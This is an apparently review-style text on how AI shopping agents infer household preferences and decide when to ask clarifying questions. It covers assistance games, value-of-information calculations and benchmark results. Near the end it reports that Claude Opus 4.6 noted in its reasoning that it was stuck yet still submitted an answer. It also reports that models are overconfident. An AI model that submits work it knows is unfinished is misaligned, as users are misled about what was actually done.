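For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, and the assistant never saw the plan. With its help, a simulated builder needed 158 actions instead of 200 and completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra row. In a separate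 study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

Minecraft is easier than grocery shopping in one respect, because every block is either right or wrong. The assistant also depends on a good model of how people behave, and this dependence leaves the whole approach open to criticism.

### When the model of the shopper is wrong

Suppose a parent buys chocolate biscuits every week. They may like the biscuits, or they may regret buying them but lack the willpower to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't settle such questions. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which includes the person's biases and turns the reward function into actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from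 that reward function.

One might hope to pick the simplest explanation, but that doesn't help. Three very simple explanations fit everything the parent buys:

- The parent wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The parent wants exactly what they buy and always gets it.
- The parent hates everything they buy and always picks the worst option.

All three predict the same basket, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument they are likely to be simpler than the realistic account, which has to describe human weaknesses in detail. More data wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the agent can predict the person's behavior perfectly. The agent also needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

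Smaller errors in the model can also distort the preferences it infers. In the simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating an irrational person as noisily rational hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself. For example, a shortsighted person may walk past a larger reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to notice it. If the model assumes they saw the reward, it will infer that they didn't want it.

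The main reply comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They confirm that a tiny error in the model of a person can make the inferred preferences wildly wrong, but their proof places the error exactly on the actions that the agent happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under milder conditions they prove a limit:

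expected squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and c is a constant that depends on how sharply choices respond to preferences. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more attractive never makes a person less likely to pick it. When it holds, halving the error in the model halves the worst expected error.

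*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) also relaxes the assumptions, solving assistance games without requiring the person to be fully rational. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people who are slightly mistaken about their goal or more erratic than the agent assumes. Being more erratic is fairly harmless because it shrinks all the inferred preferences by the same factor, which preserves their order.

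None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that the data point to a single set of preferences, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann deny. But the necessary assumptions are easy to accept for groceries. People don't usually buy food they hate, and they usually mean what they type. A shopping agent is more likely to go wrong because it doesn't know the circumstances of a purchase, such as that the dairy milk was sold out that day.

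### Real shopping histories help less than expected

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use the histories of real shoppers. It used 5,648 shopping sessions from a video platform with a built-in store. The average shopper had 187 recorded interactions, including 18 orders. The model saw a search query, part of the shopper's history and about 14 products the shopper had looked at, and had to pick the one the shopper bought. The query was either the shopper's first relevant search, which tended to be vague, or the last specific one before the purchase.

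With the vague query, GPT-5.2 picked the right product 23.8% of the time without any history and 25.6% of the time with 60 records from the same product category. The history helped slightly more with the specific query, raising the score from 33.4% to 37.4%. A conventional search model trained on such histories improved from 14.1% to 25.9% with the vague query, so the histories did contain useful information.

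Choosing among similar products was the hard part. When the researchers replaced the alternatives with random products, GPT-5.2 found the right one 95.9% of the time. This suggests that an agent shopping for a family will easily see that they want granola but will have trouble telling which of ten granolas they would choose. The score is flawed, however, because only the shopper's actual purchase counts as right, even though the platform's ranking and the available stock also influenced that purchase.

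Summarizing the purchase history may help. In *MemRerank*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that pasting a raw purchase history into a model's input often fails because the history is long and mostly irrelevant. They trained a small model to turn the history into a short list of preferences, rewarding it when the list improved the ranking of products. The list worked better than the raw history on electronics and beauty products and used far fewer words. In *APeB*, by contrast, extracting preferences as a separate step helped two models modestly and did not help GPT-5.2. Training the summarizer on the final ranking may explain the difference, though the two tests also used different data.

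### Preferences from earlier conversations

People also reveal preferences in conversation. *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, built at Alibaba, of whether an agent can find and use these preferences. The test includes about 1.3 million products from the online store Lazada. Each of its 1,000 tasks gives the agent a short request, such as the name of a product category. The shopper's preferences are in an earlier conversation, which the researchers hid among dozens of unrelated ones about things like recipes and birthday plans. Half the tasks ask for one product, and the rest ask for several products that fit a voucher and a budget.

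The agent works in two stages. It first searches the old conversations, lists the preferences it finds and asks for confirmation. A simulated user can offer a correction before the second stage, in which the agent searches for products and checks their details. The table shows the percentage of 200 test tasks that GPT-5 completed successfully.

| How GPT-5 worked | One product | Several products | Average |
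|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages in one go | 73 | 32 | 52.5 |
| Two stages, no correction | 75 | 54 | 64.5 |
| User indicates whether the list has mistakes | 78 | 59 | 68.5 |
| User names the wrong or missing preferences | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Agent receives the right conversations | 85 | 73 | 79 |

Separating the stages helped more than the corrections did, and nearly all of that gain came from orders with several products. A grocery agent should therefore probably work out what the family prefers before filling the cart. The corrections added 4 to 5.5 percentage points, or 8 to 11 tasks. They were weaker than a real parent's would be, because the simulated user never supplied the right answer. Even when given the right conversations, GPT-5 failed on 21% of tasks, so better memory would solve only part of the problem.

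In 27 of the 69 failed runs that Yu and colleagues analyzed, the agent assumed a product had a certain feature without opening the product page. Only seven runs failed because the agent invented a preference, typically after relying on a search snippet instead of reading the whole conversation. But an invented preference early in a run misdirected every later search.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Its success rate rose from 25% to 51.5% after it learned from successful runs by GPT-4.1, and to 59.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded the final result. Rewarding each tool call as well raised it to 63.5%, almost level with GPT-5. For a memory search, the extra reward was the share of retrieved conversations that contained the relevant preferences. Qwen3-4B had practiced on 800 tasks of the same type, while GPT-5 had no such practice, so the smaller model's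 score reflects practice more than a general ability to shop.

### Too little or too much weight on a profile

In some tasks, *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a written profile of the shopper instead of old conversations. The profile includes details such as age, spending level and favorite brands, which the request leaves out. The simulated store uses products from Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, with about 120 similar items in each of the smallest categories. In some tasks, a simulated shopper starts with a vague request and reveals more when the agent asks. An attempt succeeds only if the purchase matches the target product on every requirement.

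GPT-5 had the best overall result, 32.7%. The table compares it with Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers first trained to imitate about 6,000 successful runs by GPT-4.1, then trained in the store with reinforcement learning.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B before training | After imitation only | After practice only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 40.8 | 14.1 | 32.5 | 30.2 | 38.9 |
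| Request and profile | 36.4 | 17.2 | 31.0 | 38.4 | 57.3 |
| Dialogue | 29.3 | 6.5 | 29.3 | 22.3 | 35.5 |
| Dialogue and profile | 24.1 | 13.6 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 34.4 |

Practice helped most where a profile was available and no dialogue was needed. The model learned the routine of shopping from imitation and learned to use the preferences from practice. Multiplying the match scores for attributes, options and price worked better as a reward than averaging them. When the scores are multiplied, one poor match sharply lowers the total. The profiles are probably cleaner than real ones, because a language model drafted them from requests for the target products and people then revised them.

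When Claude 4 Sonnet failed tasks that included a profile, 55.8% of its personalization errors were failures to use part of the profile, the same weakness that *EComAgentBench* found. In another 35.7%, it read too much into the profile. In the invented household, an agent that overlooks the vegetarian adult puts chicken in every dinner, while one that reads too much into the profile buys no meat for anybody. In the remaining errors, nearly 9%, the model confused what the shopper wanted now with what they usually like.

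### How a family's history misleads

A family's order history is harder to interpret than these tests suggest, because several people use one account. The household's orders might include both chicken and tofu every week. An agent that treats the account as one person will infer somebody who enjoys both, and may serve the chicken to the vegetarian. The original assistance game has the same limitation, since it assumes one person whose preferences don't change. The agent should attach each preference to a person where it can and mark the rest as unknown. (How to combine the preferences of several people is a separate problem.)

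The same caution applies to the allergy. If one adult buys almonds to eat at work, the agent may conclude that nuts are safe for the whole family. A history without nuts is also weak evidence of an allergy. Suppose that 5% of families have a nut allergy, and that 95% of those families and 30% of the others would go ten weeks without buying nuts. A family that buys none for ten weeks then has only a 14% chance of having an allergy. The agent can learn a lot about the family's milk preferences from past orders, but to establish a hard constraint such as an allergy, it needs a profile entry or an answer from a parent.

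Purchases for gifts or guests can look like new tastes. A box of expensive chocolates may have gone to a teacher, and a week with twice the usual amount of meat may mean that grandparents came to stay. There are often signs, such as a different delivery address, gift wrapping, a nearby holiday or a sudden jump in quantities. A sensible agent sets such orders aside and treats an item as a preference only after it appears in several ordinary weeks.

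Promotions and empty shelves change what a purchase reveals about a shopper's preferences. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger bag will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions about the available options often did no harm. Some of the worst results came when the best option was missing from the person's choices but the robot assumed they had rejected it.

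If a favorite product sold out and only oat milk was left on the shelf, both explanations predict the purchase equally well, so the agent's belief should stay at 50%. To recognize such cases, the agent needs a record of that day's prices and stock as well as the family's purchases. A substitute the store chose is even weaker evidence of what the family prefers, unless someone complained about it or ordered it again.

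Habits also go out of date. Children outgrow snacks, and a family can tire of a meal within a month. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modeling imperfect people assume their behavior stays fixed. A simple remedy is to give older evidence less weight. If the weight halves every eight weeks, four full-price oat milk purchases from 24 weeks ago count for an eighth as much, and the agent's confidence that the household really prefers oat milk falls from 98% to 62%. An allergy must keep its full weight, however old the record is. The agent's own automatic reorders shouldn't count as new evidence, because they would strengthen its belief in a habit the household may have dropped.

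Last week's basket is the hardest evidence to use when the request is to change it. "Healthier than last week" makes that order a baseline to improve on, so an agent that scores products by their similarity to past purchases will work against the request. The basket still shows how much milk four people drink, which bread they buy and roughly what they spend. The agent can keep the milk and bread and look for changes among the sweet cereal, biscuits and ready meals. If the message had been "order my usuals", the agent could have reordered nearly the same basket.

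### Letting the shopper correct the record

Many of these mistakes are easy for a parent to spot if the agent shows what it believes and why. A useful record might look like this:

| Stored belief | About whom | Evidence | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree nuts | One child | A parent confirmed it | Hard constraint, never expires |
| No meat or fish | One adult | A parent confirmed it | Hard constraint on that adult's meals |
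| Prefers oat milk | Unknown | Four purchases at full price | Soft preference, fades with time |
| Likes sweet cereal | Probably the children | Weekly orders | Soft preference, gives way to "healthier" |

Yu and colleagues recommend letting people inspect, correct and delete what an agent remembers. They also advise storing as little as possible and not inferring sensitive traits unless the user clearly wants that. Allergies and diets are close to being sensitive traits, which is another reason to ask a parent about them instead of guessing from receipts.

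When a user corrects the cart, the agent should also update its record of their preferences. If a parent removes almond granola because it contains nuts, and the agent records only that they rejected the brand, it may add almond biscuits next week. But it would be just as wrong to assume that nuts were the reason, because the removal alone doesn't show whether the parent objected to the nuts, the sweetness or the price.

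## Deciding whether and when to ask

The agent could ask the parent why they removed the granola. Answering would take only a few seconds, but the parent handed over the shopping to save time. If the agent asked about all forty items, it wouldn't save them any. The agent should ask when the answer is likely to improve the basket enough to justify the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. It is the expected score if the agent learns the answer before it acts, minus the expected score if it acts straight away. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the concept to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Ronald Howard in 1966. For a question q, it comes to:

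VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) × V(beliefs after the answer) − V(current beliefs)

V is the expected score of the best action under a given set of beliefs, and the sum is over all possible answers. The agent asks a question only when VoI(q) is greater than c, the penalty for asking it. If there are several candidate questions, the agent asks the one whose VoI(q) exceeds c by the most, updates its beliefs with the answer and repeats the calculation until VoI(q) is not greater than c for any question.

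Howard considered a clairvoyant who always answers correctly. The value of the clairvoyant's answer is an upper limit on the value of a real one. An answer that couldn't change the agent's choice is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. If the store sells only one brand of oat milk, the agent has no reason to ask which brand the family likes.

Here are three decisions from the household's order, with invented scores. Leaving an item out scores 0.

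| | Saturday treat | Cereal brand | Unlabeled snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent's pick is right | 70% | 90% | 98% (free of nuts) |
| Score if right | +10 | +2 | +5 |
| Score if wrong | −20 | −3 | −1,000 |
| Expected score, buying without asking | 1 | 1.5 | −15.1 |
| Expected score with the answer | 10 | 2 | 4.9 |
| Value of the answer | 9 | 0.5 | 4.9 |

For the treat, guessing scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point on average. If the agent knew what the family wanted, it would always score 10, so a question is worth up to 9. The question would be worth less if the parent hadn't really decided. If the answer led to the right treat only 90% of the time, asking would score 7 on average and the question would be worth 6.

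The assistant is unlikely to choose the wrong cereal, and a wrong choice would do little harm, so the parent's answer to a question about it is worth half a point. Few parents would want a message about it.

The small chance of nuts outweighs everything else about the snack, even though it looks like the safest purchase of the three. Buying it without checking scores −15.1 on average, so an agent that can't ask should leave it out and score 0. If the agent can ask a parent who knows what is in the snack, it can buy it in the 98% of cases where it is free of nuts, which gives an average of 0.98 × 5, or 4.9. Asking about the snack is worth less than asking about the treat, although the danger is far greater, because the agent can avoid the danger without asking by leaving the snack on the shelf.

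A simple confidence threshold can't handle all three decisions. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure will ask about the treat but buy the snack without asking. With a threshold of 95%, it will also ask a pointless question about cereal, and it will still buy the snack without asking.

The value of a question also depends on what else the store sells. Suppose the store has a similar snack, clearly labeled nut-free, that is worth 4 points because the family would like it slightly less. Asking about the unlabeled snack would then improve the expected score by only 0.98 points, and the agent could just buy the labeled one.

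The calculation can lead an agent to risk breaking a hard constraint. With a penalty of 1,000 points, buying the unlabeled snack has a positive score once the agent puts the chance that it is free of nuts above 99.5%, so a confident enough agent would buy it without checking. The agent should rule out that option before calculating any scores, as it should with any basket that breaks a hard constraint. It can then compare the remaining options, such as asking, choosing another snack or buying none.

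The formula also covers only the possibilities the agent considers. If it doesn't consider that someone might have an allergy, it will treat almond granola as an ordinary choice and find no value in asking about nuts. Once it does, a single answer about allergies can affect every packaged food in the order, while an answer about cereal affects only one line.

### Two thresholds

Software designers used this kind of reasoning well before language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft email assistant from the late 1990s. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

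Each option has one score if the user wants the service and another if they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, the expected score of acting is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

The same formula gives the scores for asking and for doing nothing. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so it tends to be the best option when the agent is only moderately sure that the user wants the action. The agent does nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below a lower threshold, asks if it is between the lower and upper thresholds, and acts if it is above the upper one.

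The thresholds are easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question about a single product, if the agent buys nothing when the answer is no:

lower threshold = c / (gain if right)

upper threshold = 1 − c / (loss if wrong)

With the scores above and a cost of 1 point per question, the results are:

| Decision | Do nothing below | Buy without asking above | Agent's estimate | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
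| Saturday treat | 10% | 95% | 70% | Ask |
| Cereal brand | 50% | 67% | 90% | Buy |
| Unlabeled snack | 20% | 99.9% | 98% | Ask |

Horvitz says the thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is more disruptive to somebody who is concentrating, so the software should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the software should act sooner. In the household example, the penalty for each question might rise from 1 point to 3 while a parent is in a meeting. The agent would then never ask about cereal, but it would still ask about the treat at 70%, because the range for asking shrinks only to 30–85%.

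LookOut also had ways to reduce the harm from a bad guess. When it couldn't find an exact time in a message, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. It waited longer before offering help with a long message, because Horvitz found in studies that people read those for longer before they wanted the calendar. Users could set the thresholds. A grocery agent could similarly put its guess for Saturday in the cart, labeled as a guess, so that a mistake is easier to correct.

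LookOut only had to make one kind of yes-or-no prediction, and its designers trained it on about 1,000 messages. A shopping agent has to make far more kinds of decisions and has no labeled examples for most of them, so it has to get its probabilities another way.

### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues have the language model list what the user might want and give each possibility a probability. The model then proposes multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, predicts how likely each answer is, and re-estimates the probabilities of what the user wants as if it had received that answer. Ordinary code can then calculate the value of each question and subtract a penalty for asking it. With three questions and four possible answers to each, the model has to revise its estimates twelve times before it asks anything.

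The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and a version of *WebShop* with details removed from the requests. They compared it with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. On the combined guessing and diagnosis task with a low penalty, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

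Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold, but somebody still has to set the scores and the penalty for asking a question. In the experiments, the researchers made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. Parents haven't given a shopping agent comparable scores, such as how many points to deduct for a disappointing Saturday dessert.

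The method also plans only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a second one, such as asking whether anyone has an allergy before asking which foods they avoid.

### Separating a vague request from a hard choice

Many agents report a single confidence score, which is hard to interpret. A low score might mean the store has dozens of similar granolas, in which case the agent should read more product pages. It might also mean the shopper hasn't said what kind they like, and more reading won't reveal that.

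Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses a prompt to separate uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the next action. Before each action, the model rates how incomplete the request is. A score of 0 means only one interpretation is possible, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't mention, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification. The model separately rates its confidence that the next action will bring it closer to finishing the task.

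To test the idea, Matsnev removed details such as color and material from half the requests in a set of *WebShop* tasks. If the agent asked for clarification on one of these, it received the full request. The table compares agents that gave one confidence score with agents that gave both scores. Precision is the percentage of the agent's clarifying questions that were about incomplete tasks, recall is the percentage of incomplete tasks on which it asked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

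| Model | F1, one score | F1, both scores | Precision, both scores | Recall, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 40.5 | 75.6 | 69.4 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 11.6 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 7.4 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.5 | 25.0 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 26.7 | 10.5 |

The average F1 rose from a low 17.7 to 45.5. But half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of about 67, and only GLM-4.7 did better than that. GPT-5.1 missed about nine in ten incomplete requests, and most of the requests it did ask about were complete. Some requests counted as complete may also have lacked details, since the original *WebShop* instructions don't describe every feature of a product. This would make the measured precision too low.

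The five models averaged an F1 of 68 on a similar test in a simulated home, where the missing detail was an object or a location. An instruction to put a mug "somewhere" is visibly incomplete, but a request for a shirt looks complete without a color, as does the household's message without the allergy.

Matsnev argues that the extra ratings distract the model from the task. Across all five tests, including three without altered requests, average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with both scores. With 100 tasks per model and test, that difference could be chance. Some individual results are stronger evidence, such as GPT-5.1's drop from 32.1% to 19.2% on a test that uses copies of real websites.

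### Why the estimates can be wrong

A well-calibrated agent is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers group attempts by reported confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its actual success rate, and average the gaps. Matsnev found average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points for GPT-5.1, depending on the prompt and test. The model was overconfident in every case.

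An overconfident agent undervalues questions. Suppose it reports 97% confidence in its choice of Saturday treat when its real chance of being right is 70%. It will value asking about the treat at 0.9 points instead of 9, so it won't ask if each question deducts 1 point.

The snack leaves far less room for error. If the agent puts the chance that it is free of nuts at 99.95% instead of 98%, the expected score for buying it rises from −15.1 to +4.5. An error of less than two percentage points is enough to reverse the decision, and Matsnev's results suggest that models make much larger errors. This is another reason to treat allergies as hard constraints.

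Matsnev suggests that a model that has already chosen an action tends to justify it instead of looking for problems. Its confidence scores can still help rank decisions, so an agent could ask first about the ones it is least sure of, but the scores need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities. A store could check how often shoppers removed products that the agent had been 90% sure of, and adjust future estimates to match. This should work for cereal, which people buy often, but allergic reactions are too rare to provide enough data.

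A developer can also estimate uncertainty by running the model several times and checking how often its answers differ, using the probabilities the model gives to each word, or training a second model to predict mistakes. Matsnev avoided these methods because they need extra computing time, labeled data or access that commercial models often don't provide. Repeating all 120 actions of a grocery order ten times would be wasteful, but the assistant could repeat only the choice of Saturday treat with little extra computing time.

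### When the answer arrives too late

The value of an answer also depends on how much the agent has already done. If it learns on line 35 that one adult is vegetarian, it may have to replan most of the dinners. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If 12 of the first 20 actions depended on what "healthier" means, at most 40% of the answer's original value is left. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

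In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC published an experiment on when agents receive missing details. They took 84 incomplete requests from *LHAW*, the study of missing details by Pu and colleagues, and stopped the agents from asking questions. Instead, they supplied the missing detail partway through the task in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed when given the full request. In other runs, the agents had the full request from the start or never received the detail.

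Each model tried each version of a task three times, for a total of 6,048 runs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three sets of tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on the online-tool tasks from MCP-Atlas. The table shows the percentage of MCP-Atlas cases solved in at least one of three tries, where a case is one task with one model.

| Missing information | Cases | Full request | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
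|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 18 | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input | 28 | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Context | 5 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start. Agents that learned it 10% of the way through a task had a success rate 38 percentage points higher than agents that never learned it. The gain fell to 10 points at 30%, 4 points at halfway, and zero by 70%. One task required data in a format suitable for spreadsheets. Agents that learned early that this meant CSV produced the right file. By halfway, two of the three models had already started processing the data as JSON instead and had to discard several steps.

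Gulati and colleagues conclude that providing missing inputs, such as which file or database to use, stays useful until about halfway through a task. Agents can find some of this information by exploring. In one example, an agent that didn't know which table held the customer records searched the database until it found the right one. The MCP-Atlas figures only weakly support the halfway estimate, since the gain had already fallen to 3 points, or about one case in 28, at 30% of the way through.

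The code repair results fit the conclusion better but don't show the same sharp drop for goals. Learning a missing input 10% of the way through a task raised success by 37 points, and learning it halfway through raised it by 16. Learning a missing goal raised success by 40 points at 10% and by 25 at 90%. Some of these tasks took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

On MCP-Atlas, agents did equally badly whether the request was complete or missing a detail, so the results show nothing about constraints. On code repairs, learning a constraint 10% of the way through the task raised the success rate from 56% to 81%, and learning it 90% of the way through still raised it to 68%.

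Gulati and colleagues also write that answers after the halfway point leave agents worse off than no answer. That happened with missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, but the difference was only about two cases. On code repairs, answers given 70% and 90% of the way through still helped with every kind of missing information.

Agents also wasted more work when answers came late. One measure of this is the share of actions taken before the answer that didn't appear in runs where the agent had the full request from the start. On the simulated office tasks, this share rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on the waste, because some of the extra actions taught the agent something useful.

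### When agents ask by themselves

In a separate part of the experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask in 100 office-task sessions each. They warned the models in the instructions that information might be missing.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
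| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

These questions came far too late if goals matter as early as the MCP-Atlas results suggest. But the sessions used office tasks, where the timing of goal information made no clear difference, partly because agents rarely succeeded even with the full request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often than GPT-5.2 but completed 11% of its sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may have mattered more than the number, but other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

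There are other reasons not to apply the percentages directly to shopping. The tasks involved online tools, office work and code, and many results rest on 5 to 30 cases. The 300 sessions covered only seven basic tasks, and all the models are about a year old. Until the shopper pays, a grocery cart is also easier to change than much of the work in these tests. Removing chicken takes one action, so a late answer probably loses less of its value.

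The general pattern still makes sense for the household. The agent should ask what "healthier" means and how many dinners should be vegetarian before it starts to search, because the answers affect much of the basket. It needs to know about allergies before it chooses any packaged food, and about Thursday evening before it books a delivery slot. Choosing between three kinds of tortilla can wait until the agent has seen what the store sells.

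Asking early also has a drawback, because the agent may ask for something it could have found in the profile. It should first check the profile and last week's order, which takes only a few actions. If the parent is slow to reply, the agent can carry on with milk and bread, which hardly depend on the answer.

### Scoring both silence and needless questions

A test that measures only task success gives the same credit to a lucky guess and a well-timed question. A test that counts only the missing details an agent discovers rewards asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore combined two measures in HiL-Bench, the test of coding and database agents. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve:

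Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that asks nothing resolves no gaps. The table shows the scores from April 2026.

| Model | Database: precision | Database: recall | Database: Ask-F1 | Code: precision | Code: recall | Code: Ask-F1 |
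|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 57.5 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6 | 59.2 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3 | 22.7 | 32.1 | 52.3 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55.3 | 14.0 | 22.3 | 56.5 | 23.5 | 33.2 |

The GPT models asked reasonably good questions but missed about three-quarters or more of the gaps. Gemini found more gaps on the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there were irrelevant. No model resolved 40% of the gaps in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know so many common programming patterns that they fill each gap with a plausible one. Models may do the same with groceries, since they also know what a typical family buys.

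AI assistants don't always ask when they notice that information is missing. A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type of failure. In 45% of the failures classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 had noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. The GPT models failed in much the same way whether or not they could ask questions, because they rarely noticed that anything was missing.

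Training can improve both skills. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Leaving that final reward aside, asking a question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. On new tasks, the trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about when to ask.

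Ask-F1 counts every gap equally, which is reasonable in HiL-Bench because any unresolved gap makes the task fail, but it would be a poor measure for groceries. Suppose an order has four gaps: the allergy, the Saturday treat, the cereal brand and the kind of tortilla. An agent that asks about everything except the allergy gets an Ask-F1 of 86%, while one that asks only about the allergy gets 40%. A grocery test would need to weight each gap by the harm a wrong guess could do and subtract points for each question.

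### How often a working agent asks

Laboratory tests can't show how often people accept questions in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data from everyday use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

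People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something went wrong.

Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. When people interrupted the agent, they did so 32% of the time to correct it or supply missing technical context. Some of those interruptions probably replaced a question the agent should have asked, although the data can't show how many.

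Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. Claude also did the classification, and the data cover only one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026. It is still a good sign that Claude asks more often on more complex tasks, because an agent with no sense of its own uncertainty would have little reason to do so.

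Programmers often watch a coding agent work and can stop it when they see a mistake. A parent who sends a grocery order and puts the phone away won't see the mistake in time, so a shopping agent has to notice more of the details missing from the request itself.

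## Asking questions the shopper can answer

Once the agent has decided that a question is worth interrupting the shopper for, it still has to choose which question to ask. A question can fail because the answer wouldn't change what the agent buys, or because the shopper can't answer it.

### How much an answer reveals

Information gain measures how much a question reduces the agent's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. Suppose the agent has narrowed the cereal down to eight products and rates each as equally likely to be the one the family wants. Its uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

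"Should it be chocolate?" splits the cereals 4/4. Either answer leaves four cereals, or 2 bits, so the question gains 1 bit. "Should it contain nuts?" splits them 6/2. A no leaves six cereals (2.58 bits) and a yes leaves two (1 bit):

information gain = 3 − (6/8 × 2.58 + 2/8 × 1) = 0.81 bits

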